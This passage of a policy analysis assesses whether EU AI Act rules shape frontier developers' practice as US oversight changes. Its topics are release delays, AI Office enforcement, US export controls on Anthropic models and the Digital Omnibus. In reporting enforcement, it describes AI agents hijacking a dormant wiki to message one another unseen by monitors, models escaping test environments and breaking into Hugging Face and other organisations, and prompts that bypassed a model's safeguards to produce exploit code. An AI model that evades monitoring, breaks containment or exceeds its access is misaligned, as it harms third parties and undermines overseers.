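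Independent evaluation is a less encouraging example. New York and California considered requiring it of frontier developers but dropped the requirement, while Illinois kept one. The Code requires it, with exceptions, yet OpenAI still publicly describes it as optional. The European rule's influence is harder to find where it requires something the industry has resisted elsewhere.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found even less influence in privacy policies. It reports that AI companies' policies still follow the GDPR's terminology, but that the AI Act has left "only faint traces". Of the companies it examined, only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the Act, in a supplementary document. This weakens the persistence claim less than it might seem to, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only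 about three months, and they concern testing and documentation that a company would not normally describe in a privacy policy.

Labelling may spread further than the theory suggests. OpenAI attaches metadata and invisible watermarks to images, is extending its marks to audio, and has committed to work on text under the separate European code on labelling. Its description of the marks does not limit them to European users. Few people will notice a watermark, so a developer gains little by removing it outside Europe. But OpenAI had worked on such marks for years before the European duty applied, so the law may also have reinforced this practice but did not create it.

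### Models that Europe received late or not at all

In 2024, Meta decided not to launch its latest multimodal Llama model, which could handle text, audio, images and video, in Europe. According to CEPA, Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This was a partial exit, since Meta stayed in Europe but kept a product out.

The delay arose from a dispute over personal data. Meta had sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opposed the plan, and Meta paused it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) also links the delay to the GDPR. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would not take effect for more than a year.

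In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, measured how common such decisions are. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

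| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in access to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one web app | None |

GovAI found 68 cases in all, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. It tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

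Most releases therefore reached Europe on time, and Meta, the company that refused the Code, held back the largest share. The 71-day delay affected the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, but developers in Europe could build applications on the model from the day of its American release. Under the present rules, that access would have placed the model on the EU market, so Anthropic's duties would have applied immediately, even though ordinary users had to wait.

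The researchers identified data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Products that use images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text products. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

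The British figures help separate these causes because the UK has data protection rules similar to the EU's but is not subject to the AI Act. If the UK is a fair guide to what would have happened without the Act, the Act could account for at most the four-point difference between the two rates. GovAI's alternative explanation for that difference is that European data protection authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to AI. The comparison is rough, because the UK is a smaller market and companies might treat it differently for commercial reasons.

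Competition law is a third possible cause. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest digital platforms treat rivals and users. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies often cite the law when they delay products. It has applied only since 2023, so its full effect may not yet be visible. GovAI's sample is also poorly suited to detecting that effect because it covers releases of language models, while competition law is more likely to matter when a company builds AI into a phone, a search engine or a messaging service.

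Public explanations deserve some scepticism, since a company that blames a regulator for a delay does not have to admit that its product was not ready. Taylor Wessing describes the legal position of one OpenAI feature in Europe as somewhat ambiguous, but OpenAI announced in October 2024 that it would launch the feature across the EU. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the law had required the delay or OpenAI had just been cautious.

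Industry surveys have the same problem. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, commissioned the polling company TechnoMetrica to survey more than 1,000 small technology firms. Jones (2025) reports in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that nearly 60% of the European firms said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of the American ones. The App Association estimated that delayed AI models and launches cost the average European or British firm between €94,000 and €322,000 a year.

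The trade group has an interest in lighter regulation, and the firms surveyed may not know which law caused a delay. The American figure is also high for a country with no general federal law on AI, which suggests that many respondents had other rules in mind. The survey may well reflect real frustration among small firms, but it cannot show that the AI Act has led a frontier developer to hold back a model.

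When companies keep a product out of Europe, some Europeans get it anyway. Fortune (2025) found online guides explaining how to reach Sora, OpenAI's video generator, through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. This access is a nuisance for European regulators, but it does little to support the persistence claim because it does not extend European rules to Americans.

Delays have become less common, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Developers could sell a model to Americans before finishing its European tests, but they seem to have rarely done so, at least before the Commission had the power to fine them.

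Restricted models, which developers offer only to selected organisations, are the exception. GovAI lists several offered this way in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. It concludes that American national security policy may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does, because an American export order had led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and the widely available Fable.

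Developers can still bring restricted models to Europe. In May 2026, OpenAI began a programme to provide its most advanced cyber models to European security agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The programme probably brought those models under the AI Office's supervision.

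## The first months of enforcement

The AI Office took up its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 with a small technical staff. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. That is about two for each of the roughly eighteen models that Epoch AI had counted above the 10^25 threshold. The two staff counts probably include many of the same people.

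The Commission then announced that 38 more people would monitor AI companies, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). If they are in addition to the staff Virkkunen counted in June, the office now has about 180 people, though many of them do other work, such as promoting European AI.

The office can also call on the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June for two years. They include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 study of the Brussels effect in AI. Most members work in academia and advise in a personal capacity. They give the office expertise that it would struggle to hire, but they have other jobs and cannot replace a permanent team of inspectors.

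### The requests of 24 August

Three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so it dealt with the office directly. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

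Virkkunen described those questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October she added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

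The Commission has not published the answers about evaluators, which should show whether OpenAI does more for the AI Office than it commits to in its public framework.

The Commission sent a separate set of questions, on copyright, to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The duty to publish had applied for a year without enforcement, and many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none, though the task is cheap and simple.

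The Commission sent the requests on safety to only some developers, because it had already been in close contact with the others. Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first. In October she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that if a company ignores one, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine the company for not replying. A developer could therefore stall for some time without risking a fine, though it would attract attention.

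### Reports from people outside the office

The office also opened three channels for information that companies might not volunteer: a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool, and a way for businesses that build on someone else's model to report problems with it. The whistleblower tool could matter most for frontier developers, because often only employees know what happens in internal tests. But most of those employees work in the United States, where European law can do little to protect them from dismissal.

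An incident that became public in September shows why the office needs such channels. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in some 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this after both OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had missed it. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters found that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

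OpenAI has since sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about what a company will change. He would not say when the report arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report without undue delay.

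The rules may not have required a report. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on a breach or a type of damage, but the agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm. The Code sets no clear deadline for reporting an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended but without obvious consequences, even though a regulator would want to hear about such behaviour before it causes damage.

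### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most important inquiries concern break-ins by AI models over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Ten days later, Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews.

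This is the clearest sign so far of what European law adds. Both companies disclosed some information voluntarily, but the Commission wanted more and had the power to demand it. Both have replied, though it is not known whether the Commission learned much from the replies that was not in the voluntary documents.

On 9 October, Virkkunen held a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about the incidents. The experts told her that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also discussed whether models were becoming harder to monitor and whether AI systems were starting to improve themselves.

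The panel then helped the office write further questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the office asked the companies about:

- every instance in which a model had broken out of containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what they had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result.

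In November the Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The follow-up questions go well beyond the August ones. A request for every instance could reveal incidents that the companies never made public, and a company that left one out would risk a fine for incomplete information. That fine would be much easier to defend than one for the break-ins, because it would not depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing. The question about changes is the most relevant to the persistence claim. OpenAI and Anthropic run many of their tests in the United States, so a change in how they contain models there would protect Americans too.

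On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could open that month or slip to January. Its sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Two days later, The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings or accused either company of breaking the law.

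The Commission's case against OpenAI may be easier to make than its case against Anthropic. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe. OpenAI plainly has duties for that model, even if lawyers dispute whether it has any for the unreleased research model that carried out more of the attack. Both companies could also argue that the Commission is trying to punish them for conduct before August 2026, when it gained the power to fine.

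Virkkunen told interviewers in October that companies should not put systems they consider very dangerous on the market. This is sensible advice for protecting customers, but it would do little to keep such a model under the AI Office's supervision if the company went on using it internally.

### What American authorities could compel

The European inquiries are weaker evidence for the persistence claim than they would otherwise be, because Washington could investigate the same incidents. By 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. These demands work much like subpoenas, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce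 them.

So both authorities could compel documents. They differ more in what they can do next.

| | European Commission | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents about the incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Require reports of serious incidents without asking | Yes, for models on the EU market | No general duty for AI developers |
| Test the model itself | Yes | No specific power |
| Punish an inadequate risk assessment | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Only if it amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice |
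| Fine a first offence | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Generally not |

The FTC relies on a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can act if a company misled its customers about safety, but it has no federal standard for how well a developer must contain a model in testing. But the FTC does not have to show that a company had placed a model on the European market, which is the European Commission's main difficulty.

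Courts are another route. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiff can demand internal documents. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. OpenAI also delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request, according to DW, although the order Trump signed in June made such cooperation voluntary. The European Commission has far stronger formal powers but has not publicly delayed or restricted any frontier model.

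This makes the test of the persistence claim less favourable to Europe than it first appears. The repeal of Biden's order ended a set of regular reports but left general laws that an agency could use after something went wrong. European law restores part of that reporting and adds a standard set in advance. It also makes the inquiries partly independent of American politics, since a change of policy in Washington could end the FTC's investigation but not the Commission's.

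Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want an American equivalent. On 24 September they introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, less than a tenth of the maximum European fine for Anthropic based on its half-year rate of sales.

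### Can the office check what companies tell it?

The AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. Developers report how much computing power they used, run most of the tests, choose the outside evaluators and decide whether an incident is serious. DIGITAL SME makes the same point about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, but almost everything else the public knows about it comes from OpenAI.

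Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by early October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament also signed it, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By Uuk's account, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with every power it has if necessary, from evaluating models to fining companies and taking models off the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies say about computing power and test results, and to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

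Verification is the most useful of these proposals. A developer that understates its computing power can drop out of the law's top tier, and if the office cannot repeat a test, it has to take the result on trust. The call for the office to use all its powers is a less persuasive criticism of the first four months, because the office could hardly have fined anyone before reading the replies. The criticism will become fair if the office is still only exchanging letters a year from now.

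The Commission has publicly answered its critics by saying that it is enforcing the rules and will keep doing so. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that it stood "ready to take all necessary steps". It has also taken early steps to build the capacity that the signatories want. The office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. Another workshop covered the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission's own description of its work in December mentions only requests for information, so it has apparently not yet used its power to test their models itself.

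### How the inquiries could end

A fine would show that the Commission is willing to punish a large American company under the AI Act, but the reason for it would matter more than the amount. A fine for a late report or an incomplete answer would show little more than that developers cannot ignore the regulator. A fine for failing to assess the risks of an unreleased model would extend European oversight to the models it has the most trouble reaching. The company would almost certainly appeal, and the extension would be uncertain until the EU's courts had ruled. Even if they upheld the fine, the company could pay it and change nothing in its American laboratories.

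A settlement might therefore be better evidence for the persistence claim. The Act lets a developer offer commitments, and if a developer committed to containing all its tests more securely, wherever they took place, a European rule would be changing practice in America. But the companies had strong reasons to improve their containment after such embarrassing incidents, so a commitment might only record what they had already done. And if the Commission kept the terms confidential, outsiders could not check whether the companies followed them.

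Quiet closure is the hardest outcome to interpret. The Commission might be satisfied with the companies' changes, which would be compatible with the persistence claim. It might have concluded that the Act does not cover testing, which would confirm that the claim applies only to models on the market. Or it might have given in to political pressure, which would be more damaging to the claim because companies would learn that they could escape even the duties that clearly apply to them. If the Commission gave no reasons, developers would probably draw their own conclusions from whether it asked such detailed questions after the next incident.

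## Political pressure on the European rules

The persistence claim assumes that European rules stay in place when American politics change. The US government can undermine that assumption by stopping a company from selling a model in Europe, by making it risky to apply European rules to Americans, or by pressing the EU to loosen its rules. There have been examples of each since 2025, though the AI Act was often not the target.

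### The export ban of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of American export controls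 on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours a rule about foreigners led it to shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Companies sometimes apply European rules worldwide for much the same reason.

According to Anthropic, which wanted the ban lifted, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same. It argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, although it supported giving the government the power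 to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised American agencies earlier access to its strongest models, advance copies of its threat reports and computing power for their tests.

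Within 18 days, Washington had therefore obtained a change to a model sold worldwide, which is more than the Commission has publicly achieved under the AI Act. This complicates the persistence claim, which concerns a home government that withdraws from oversight. The Trump administration had no mandatory safety rules for frontier models, but it could use a general power to take one off the market. It could also drop the matter just as quickly, without explaining why.

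### What a ban does to European duties

The AI Act has no special rule for a model that a foreign government has blocked, so how the Act applies depends mainly on when that government imposes the ban.

| When the American ban arrives | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Before any version reaches the EU market | Probably none for that model |
| After release, for a limited time | They continue, though the developer has little European use to monitor |
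| After release, permanently | The developer must keep its records, but European oversight loses most of its purpose once the model is retired |

Fable 5 had almost certainly been on the EU market for three days, so Anthropic still had to keep its technical file and manage the model's risks after the suspension. However, the Commission could not fine Anthropic for any failure until August.

Hardly any Europeans had access to Mythos 5, but it shares an underlying model with Fable. The Commission's guidelines therefore probably treat the two as one model, in which case the duties on Fable would also cover Mythos. Washington would have to block every version of a model to keep it entirely outside the Act.

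A ban could also leave a developer unable to obey both European and American law. The AI Office can fine a developer that refuses it access for an evaluation, but the office's staff are foreign nationals, so giving them access during those 18 days would have broken American law. The office might have appointed American experts to do the testing, or asked for documents that the export rules allowed Anthropic to send. Neither would fully replace testing by the office's own staff.

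The worst case for the persistence claim is an export ban combined with free sale at home. Americans could then use a model that Europeans had no legal power to examine. Something similar happened between 26 and 30 June, when some American organisations had Mythos 5 but foreigners did not, although the US government was at least watching closely. A permanent ban would be expensive for the companies because they would lose foreign sales of the model. The June directive also locked out foreign staff who help build Anthropic's models.

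### The long wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited much longer than 18 days. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic also declined an invitation to the Parliament, citing short notice. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said the AI Office would make sure it got access if needed once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

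Anthropic offered ENISA access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU then had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still settling the terms when the export ban came. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement" with the company (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The agency still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

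The legal ban covered only 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the confirmation. European security arrangements explain some of the rest. The US government may also have influenced the timing after the ban ended, because Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. Nobody has published enough information to determine how much of the delay each factor caused.

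OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. But the agency already had access to earlier OpenAI models, so it did not have to negotiate from the beginning, and the US government had not blocked Astra.

The Next Web presents ENISA's access as an early example of Article 55 being applied. That seems wrong, because Article 55 sets out what developers must do, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate models. The Commission has not said that it used this power here. The prospect of its use may have helped secure access, which came less than six weeks after enforcement began, but as far as outsiders know, Anthropic agreed voluntarily.

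The June ban caused an outcry in Europe. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, expected little short-term economic harm, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models were still available. He also thought Europe could gain leverage by hosting the data centres that American developers badly need.

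Data centres would give Europe something to bargain with, but Washington could still restrict the models running in them. As a reader commenting on Shamir's article noted, the directive applied to the company, wherever its servers were. Europe's bargaining power comes from what American companies would lose, and an administration that considers a model dangerous may accept that loss.

### Raising the cost of European rules at home

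A less drastic way to weaken the Brussels effect is to make it risky for companies to give Americans the European version of a product. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, tried this in a letter to thirteen technology companies on 21 August 2025. He worried that companies might "simplify compliance" by censoring Americans or weakening their security even where foreign law did not require it. He also warned that foreign governments might be counting on companies to apply "uniform policies across jurisdictions", which is the de facto Brussels effect.

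Ferguson relied on the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company might deceive customers if it promised strong encryption and then weakened it for a foreign government, or if it did not tell them that its content rules were due to a foreign law. It might also act unfairly by applying a foreign country's censorship to people outside that country.

The letter named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, one on online safety and one on investigatory powers. It did not mention the AI Act. CyberInsider's *FTC warns tech giants against enabling foreign censorship and surveillance* lists the recipients, who included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

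Ferguson's argument would be hard to use against most of the AI Act's duties on frontier developers. The letter objects to weaker security, but developers who follow the Code of Practice would have to strengthen theirs. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon does not censor anyone. The argument would be easier to use against filters that prevent manipulation, because a critic could describe a refusal to write political messages as foreign censorship. A developer could answer a claim of deception by telling customers why the filter exists. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, which is difficult when they can switch to another chatbot.

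In the economic theory, the legal risk adds to the cost of serving Americans with the European version. In the earlier example, a company saved $380 million by applying a training rule everywhere. A second model would be worthwhile only if the expected legal cost exceeded that amount. It was already cheaper to limit a notice or filter to Europe. The FTC's warning therefore mostly discourages practices that companies had little reason to extend to Americans.

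The same argument could still be applied more specifically to AI. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the FTC to explain when state rules that require changes to a model's truthful outputs conflict with the FTC Act. A similar statement about European rules would be a much more direct threat than the August letter.

### Tariffs, trade investigations and visa bans

Tariffs and visa bans put pressure on European officials more than on American companies. On 25 August 2025, four days after the FTC letters, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes, rules or regulations he considered discriminatory. His post named digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations. It did not name the AI Act, but its threat against "rules" in general was broad enough to cover it. The magazine Verdict links the Act to Trump's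 complaint that such laws are designed to harm or discriminate against American technology.

In September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unfair. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral among them.

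Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. Breton had overseen work on both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, but the department said it barred the five because they had pushed American platforms to censor Americans.

| American action | Main target | Aimed at the AI Act? |
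|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by the US Mission to the EU, 2025 | The Code of Practice | Yes |
| FTC letters, August 2025 | Digital Services Act and two British laws | No |
| Tariff threat, August 2025 | Digital taxes and laws on online services and markets | Not by name |
| Threat of a trade investigation, September 2025 | A competition fine on Google | No |
| Visa bans, December 2025 | Online content rules and campaigns | No |
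| Export directive, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | No |

The clearest American opposition to the AI Act's rules for frontier developers was diplomatic. According to Verdict, the US Mission to the EU formally argued against adopting the Code of Practice. The Commission published it anyway in July 2025, and most of the large American developers signed at least the safety chapter.

Threats over other laws could still affect the AI Act, because the Commission enforces those laws too. Officials who expect tariffs after fining a social network may hesitate to fine OpenAI. So far, the threats do not seem to have stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google days after Trump's August post, and in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Its caution towards OpenAI and Anthropic could be due simply to timing, since the AI Office's enforcement powers date only from August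 2026.

American pressure sometimes works. In August 2025, US officials said Britain had dropped its demand for a way into Apple users' encrypted data, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms Not to Weaken Data Privacy* (2025). But Britain's demand applied to one company, whereas repealing an EU law requires a proposal from the Commission and approval from both the Parliament and the member governments.

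### How the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act

The EU did go through that procedure for part of the AI Act. In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and Euronews (2025) reported that it was still ruling out a pause in September. But on 19 November, it proposed a long delay to the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

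Lawmakers separated the AI part from the rest of the package to finish it before the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, the Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July.

| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus changed |
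|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed by 12 months |
| Training staff to understand AI | Companies must support it but need not ensure a particular level |
| Machinery | Moved largely to its own safety law |
| Marking AI-generated content | Four more months for systems already on the market |
| Intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | New bans |
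| Developers' duties on general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| Code of Practice | The Commission can no longer approve it through a formal implementing act |
| AI Office | More powers over AI systems |

The delay to the high-risk rules matters to Europeans. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that biased software could deny people loans without their knowledge, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). But these rules mostly concern particular uses of AI, and there was little theoretical reason to expect many of them to spread to America.

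The change to the Code is minor. Under the original Act, the Commission could have approved a code and given it general validity across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, removes that option on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The AI Office's new powers matter more for frontier developers. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems it can inspect offices in the EU, question staff, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It must also publish decisions that make commitments binding or find a breach, which would help outsiders judge a settlement. The new powers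 do not cover the underlying models as such or allow inspections in California.

### American pressure or European worries?

The official reasons for the delay are practical. The standards were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. These reasons are credible, because a company cannot easily prove it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure compliance.

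A senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the AI Act, according to PYMNTS. Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* attributes the delay to intense business lobbying and perceived American pressure. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* also names the United States as one source of pressure, and says that the Commission tried without much success to present the changes as minor.

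European worries about competitiveness began before Trump's second term. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued in a September 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. American companies also lobbied, so some of the American pressure came from business rather than from Washington. Verdict cites campaign groups' estimate that large technology companies spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025.

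Late standards and complaints from European businesses explain the Omnibus better than American pressure does, although that pressure probably made the Commission readier to abandon its promise not to delay. The contents of the Omnibus are better evidence for this than anyone's account of the motives. If Washington had been the main force behind it, the Omnibus would probably have cut the rules on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies and which the US Mission had opposed. Those rules survived, and the AI Office gained powers over the same companies. The largest relief went to businesses that make or use high-risk systems, many of which are European.

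The rest of the package, which is still under negotiation, will be a harder test. It would change the GDPR, the rules on electronic privacy and the Data Act, all of which Verdict lists among the laws over which Trump threatened tariffs. One proposal would let companies use Europeans' personal data to train AI models, according to To Vima's *EU Delays 'High Risk' AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback*. That would ease the main legal cause of past delays to AI releases in Europe. It would not change frontier developers' safety duties, so even a large American victory on privacy need not weaken the persistence claim.

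The Omnibus shows how quickly the protection could disappear. It went from a proposal to a binding amendment in just over eight months, which is far slower than revoking an executive order in a day but well within one presidential term.

### Who may set the rules?

The pressure reflects a real disagreement about democracy. Americans elect neither the European Parliament nor the governments in the Council, and they can't vote out the officials who run the AI Office. When an American company applies a European rule at home to save money, its customers there are affected by a decision made by people who aren't accountable to them.

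The objection is strongest in the situation the persistence claim describes. Suppose Americans elect a president who promises to repeal AI rules, and he repeals them. If the same practices continue because of EU rules, the voters don't get the policy they voted for. Supporters of the repealed rules may welcome that result, but they would probably object if a foreign government kept in place an American policy they had voted to end.

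The Code also contains judgements on which democracies differ. It calls for developers to assess whether a model could manipulate large populations, which requires someone to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. It also calls for them to look for risks to fundamental rights, which European and American law balance differently. The Omnibus describes its new bans on AI-generated sexual images as "justified interferences" with freedom of expression. An American court would ask whether such a ban was compatible with the First Amendment, which often protects speech more strongly than European law does. Many Americans would support these bans but might still want their own legislators to write them.

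Europeans can reasonably answer that every state sets the terms for selling in its own market. The United States inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans, and few people think this deprives the factory's home country of self-government. When Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025, the Commission insisted on the EU's sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. The AI Act does not require a developer to give Americans the European version of a chatbot. A developer that does so to save money is making its own commercial decision, which Congress could forbid.

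Europeans also have a direct interest in what happens in American laboratories, because a model that escapes from a test in California can break into computers in Europe. They are also affected by the decisions of an American government they don't elect. When the administration cut off Fable, Europeans lost access to it, then got it back with a stricter filter.

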